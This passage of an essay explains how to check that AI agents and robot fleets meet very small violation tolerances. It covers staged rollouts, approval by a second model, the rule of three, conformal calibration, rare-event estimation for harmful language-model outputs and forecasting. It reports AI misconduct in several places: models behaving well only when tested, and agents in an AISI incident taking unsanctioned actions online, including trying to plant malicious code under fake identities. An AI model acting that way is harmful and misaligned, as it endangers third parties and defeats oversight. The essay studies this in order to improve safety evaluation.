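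Releasing an update in stages can limit the number of violations a fault causes. Suppose the fault gives each copy a one in 10,000 chance of a violation per day. If the company installs the update on all one million copies at once, it should expect 100 violations on the first day. If it starts with 10,000 copies, it should expect one a day, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one within three days, and it can withdraw the update after a few violations. This works only if the fault causes violations early and the company notices them quickly. A fault that occurs only in snow will go undetected during a staged release in July and then affect the whole fleet in December.

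Isolating groups of copies from each other limits how far violations can spread by contact. With 100 such groups of 10,000, a chain of violations that starts in one group can involve at most 10,000 copies. But the isolation has to work in practice, and it failed for OpenAI's agents. It also doesn't protect against a message or a date that triggers the same fault in every group.

The company could also require a second model to approve each risky action. If that model missed one forbidden act in a thousand, independently of the first model's errors, the expected number of violations would fall from one a day to one every thousand days. If it shared enough misconceptions with the first model to miss half of the forbidden acts, the number would fall only to one every two days. Kim and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they used language models to grade other models. The graders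 overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes.

Finally, a central switch could stop every copy after the first few violations. It would help against faults that show up gradually, but it would come too late if all the copies failed within the same minute. It also adds a new common cause of failure, because a false alarm would stop a million robots at once, some of them halfway over a crossing. The designer therefore has to count the harm from a sudden halt towards the same limit.

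## Can anyone check that a very small tolerance is met?

Nobody can observe a probability directly, so an inspector has to infer it from how often violations happen. Suppose she watches n independent trials and sees no violation. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same expression gave the 299 scenarios for a planner's 1 per cent limit and the 3,000 or so samples with which Akella and colleagues test a controller. For 95 per cent confidence, the inspector sets

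(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials support a limit of 3 per cent, and a limit of one in a million needs three million clean trials. The 95 per cent means that if a system is over the limit, an inspector who follows the rule has at most a one in twenty chance of approving it. It isn't the probability that this particular system complies, which also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand.

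One delivery robot making 10,000 trips a year would need 300 years to complete the test. A fleet of 10,000 robots could complete it in 11 days, but if their true risk were just over the limit, they would hit about three people during the test. Simulating the trips would avoid these injuries, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulator.

The test also fails most systems that comply. A robot whose risk is exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million trips without a collision. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, its risk must be about one in 58 million. If the inspector allows one collision, the test needs 4.7 million trips. At aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the rule would require three billion hours without a failure, so regulators rely heavily on analysing the parts of an aircraft.

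### Fleets and tails

To keep the chance of any violation to 1 per cent a day, the company with a million copies had to limit each copy to one in 100 million. Checking that limit by the rule of three takes 300 million copy-days without a violation, which the whole fleet would need 300 days to accumulate. Starting more copies wouldn't reliably shorten the wait, because copies that run on the same day share updates and triggers, so they aren't independent trials. The company would probably update the model several times during those 300 days. After each update the count starts again, unless somebody can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

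A cap on CVaR needs even more data, because the inspector has to learn how bad the violations are as well as how often they happen. Of 1,000 runs, only ten belong to the worst 1 per cent. The inspector would need about 100,000 runs to estimate the average loss in that 1 per cent as precisely as 1,000 runs allow for the overall average. That figure assumes losses vary no more in the tail than elsewhere, but they usually do, which raises the number of runs needed.

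The worst losses may also be missing from the data altogether. Let L be the largest possible loss. After n clean runs, she can't exclude a 3/n chance of losing L, so without further information the best she can conclude is

CVaR ≤ 3L/(nα).

For the fleet, L is a million violations in one day. Showing that CVaR at 1 per cent is at most 10 would take 30 million days without a violation, or about 82,000 years. An inspector can realistically check a cap on CVaR only if something else keeps L small, such as a robot's low top speed.

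### Choosing the underestimated risks

So far the inspector has tested one system that somebody else picked. An agent that tests many actions and then chooses among them has a further problem. Suppose it has 1,000 possible actions, each with a true 5 per cent risk of a violation, and a tolerance of 1 per cent. It simulates each action 100 times and permits those with at most one violation. The chance that an action passes is

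0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 3.7 per cent,

so about 37 actions pass. The agent picks the most useful of the 37 and runs five times the permitted risk.

The simulations were accurate, and their average over all 1,000 actions would be very close to 5 per cent. The error comes from keeping only the actions that did well by chance in the simulations. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimiser's curse.

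If ten of the thousand actions are safe, with a true risk of 0.5 per cent, about nine of them pass, but so do about 37 of the other 990, and four in five of the permitted actions still break the limit. If the risky actions are also more useful, as a fast route often is, the agent will nearly always choose one of them. An agent that can think of a million actions has even more lucky results to choose from.

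One remedy is to test the chosen action again with fresh data. An inspector runs 299 new simulations of that action alone and approves it only if none of them produces a violation. An action with a 5 per cent risk then has about a one in five million chance of passing, and 299 simulations add little computation to the 100,000 already run.

The protection weakens if the agent is allowed to keep submitting candidates. Suppose 37 candidates each have a risk of 1.1 per cent, just over the limit. Each has a 3.7 per cent chance of passing the fresh test, so an agent that submits them one after another has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. An inspector can keep the chance of any wrong approval at the original 5 per cent across 1,000 submissions by requiring 986 clean simulations for each.

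In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues built this separation into a family of learning methods called Seldonian algorithms. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and sets the confidence with which the algorithm must avoid it. The algorithm picks a candidate using one part of the data, tests it on another, and returns no solution if the candidate fails. The guarantee assumes that the data represent the conditions of use. With a tolerance of one in a million and only a few thousand records, a general-purpose test of this kind would reject every candidate.

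### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

Another remedy is to plan for the worst probabilities that the data leave plausible, as Lu and Yi do in their certificate. For each combination of state and action, they keep every distribution whose distance from the observed frequencies is at most

κ = [ (d − 1) × ln(n + 1) + ln(|S| × |A| / ζ) ] / n.

Here n is the number of samples of each combination, d is the largest number of states that can follow an action, and ζ is the permitted chance that the true distribution falls outside one of the sets. The distance measure lets a set include outcomes nobody has observed.

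Suppose an action can lead only to a safe state or to a violation, and all n samples were safe. The highest plausible probability of a violation is then almost exactly κ. With ten states, three actions and a ζ of 5 per cent, three million samples of each combination of state and action give a bound of seven in a million, compared with one in a million from the rule of three. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 23 million samples of each combination. The extra samples allow the agent to look at the data before it chooses a policy.

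The method also rules out many safe actions because nobody has sampled them enough. Neither remedy corrects a faulty simulator. If the simulator leaves out ice, the fresh simulations and the plausible distributions leave it out too, and an agent searching for fast routes that look safe is likely to find the icy ones.

### Calibrating a filter

Conformal risk control is a method for adjusting a system until it meets a limit. Suppose a filter gives each of a language model's answers a suspicion score and blocks those above a cut-off, so that lowering the cut-off can only reduce the number of violations. The designer collects n labelled examples and picks the highest cut-off for which

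(violations let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ.

The added 1 allows for the next example, which might be a violation. With 999 examples and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the filter may let through up to nine violations. The probability of a violation on the next example is then at most 1 per cent. The designer needs no model of how the examples arise, but the next one must come from the same source as the 999.

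A limit of one in a million requires 999,999 examples even if none of them is a violation. That is a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the sets of examples the designer might have drawn. A cut-off chosen from an unlucky set can allow violations more often than the limit.

The guarantee also averages over inputs, as Mohandas points out about conformal methods in general. A model that always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the others meets a 1 per cent limit, even though it fails everybody who asks that question.

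### Estimating events nobody has seen

The remaining way to save data is the one that Janson and colleagues used for collisions, which is to make rare events more common and correct for it afterwards. Suppose an event happens once in a million ordinary runs. An engineer changes the conditions so that it happens once in ten, and counts each occurrence as 1/100,000 because the change made it that much more likely. A thousand runs then contain about 100 occurrences, and the estimate is

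100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = one in a million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this method, called importance sampling, on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top choice for the next token, given random text from one of eight sources. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

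Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Their main extrapolation method splits each record of activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, and sometimes it can't. In one case they describe, a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, so nobody can find an input that leads to a given output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

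Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no trigger and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. They also objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Their own method divides a rare event into stages. If a one-in-a-million event consists of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, a modest sample at each stage can replace millions of complete runs. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method but more scattered.

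When checking a ban, it is safer to overestimate the probability of a violation than to underestimate it. A search that misses an action's dangers may estimate that probability as zero, which satisfies every tolerance. An agent relying on such estimates would therefore tend to pick actions whose dangers the search had missed.

The event in these experiments was a single token, which a developer could simply block. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied whole answers. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With random sampling, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 sampled. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five,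 the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

To avoid so much sampling, they drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model and reweighted them. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, or about 500 for a probability near one in 10,000. If the reduction stayed the same for rarer events, checking a limit of one in a million would still take at least 150,000 answers to each request. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that the estimate can vary widely or collapse if the less safe model seldom produces a type of failure that the original produces more often.

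Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. They then had another model reword the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. For the worst rewording, the estimate was 19 per cent. 10,000 samples are far too few to confirm the lower figure, but the jump is so large that passing on one wording is clearly little evidence that the model will pass on another.

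### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. For each prompt, let p be the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by roughly the same factor. For example, if the highest p is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the highest p will be about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 prompts and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

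They tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time.

That is impressive for a forecast of something nobody has yet seen, and useful for deciding where to look for trouble. But it is much less reliable than the rule of three, which underestimates the risk at most one time in twenty. Most of the forecasts also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for that of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues avoided this shortcut, and their estimates for 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst risks in the rest quite well. Neither team tested a forecast for billions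 of prompts, the scale that matters for a widely used model.

### Whose probability counts?

The agent and its overseer may disagree about a risk. Suppose the delivery robot has detected its brakes slipping and estimates the risk of its next trip at 10 per cent, while its owner, who sees only the fleet's records, estimates it at 0.5 per cent. A tolerance of 1 per cent would allow the trip if it applied to the owner's estimate. Applying it to the robot's estimate would prevent the trip, but would also let an overconfident robot do almost anything. Training that rewards finished deliveries could easily produce such a robot, since low estimates of risk lead to more deliveries.

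A cautious designer can require both probabilities to be within the limit. The robot then sometimes has to give up a trip that it correctly estimates to be safe, because its owner can't tell that the trip is safe. Losing those trips is worth accepting until somebody has checked the robot's estimates.

To check the robot's risk estimates, the owner can collect the occasions on which it estimated a risk of 1 per cent and see whether about one in a hundred ended in a violation. A few thousand occasions are enough, but checking estimates of one in a million would take millions. The owner should count only the actions that the robot took. In the example with 1,000 actions, the estimates are right on average but much too low for the 37 that passed.

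### When use differs from testing

All the sample sizes above assume that testing resembles use. Suppose the robots meet somebody in a silver raincoat on one trip in 1,000 during testing, and on one trip in ten in the town where they go to work. Three million clean test trips still allow a risk of one in a million, and all of it might come from raincoats. Since raincoats are 100 times as common in the town, the risk there could be one in 10,000. In general, if no situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the upper bound becomes

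3k/n.

If a situation never came up in testing, no value of k is large enough. Akella and colleagues drew their test situations evenly from all possible positions and obstacle layouts, so their confidence applies to that mixture and may not hold for a particular building. Attackers make this worse because they look for situations where a model is weakest.

A model might also detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model does this and would commit a violation in one of every hundred real tasks. Such a model would pass every test, just as a perfectly safe one would, so three million clean trials wouldn't change her 1 per cent estimate. Testing therefore can't lower her probability of a violation in the next real task below about one in 10,000.

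Wu and Hilton suggest using rare-event estimation to guard against this possibility. An engineer would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic act. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. This is a sensible research aim, but methods tested on single tokens from four-layer models are far from achieving it.

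### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives figures for much more capable agents. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs in total. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to push to get it approved. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

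Incidents occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, which is 82,000 times a tolerance of one in a million. The rate differed greatly between models: 21 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) and 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity. If the runs had been independent, the overall rate under these conditions would probably lie between 4 and 15 per cent. But if there were only two separate failures, a true rate of 1 per cent would produce two or more about a third of the time.

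The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It found the problem through general security monitoring, so earlier tests, which it is now auditing, may contain similar actions that nobody noticed.

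The number of violations also depends on what the ban forbids. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. If only actual harm is a violation, there were none in 122 runs, which supports an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent per run. If attempts count too, these agents almost certainly exceed a tolerance of one in a million per run under these conditions, because at that rate the chance of even one violation in 122 runs would be only about one in 8,000.
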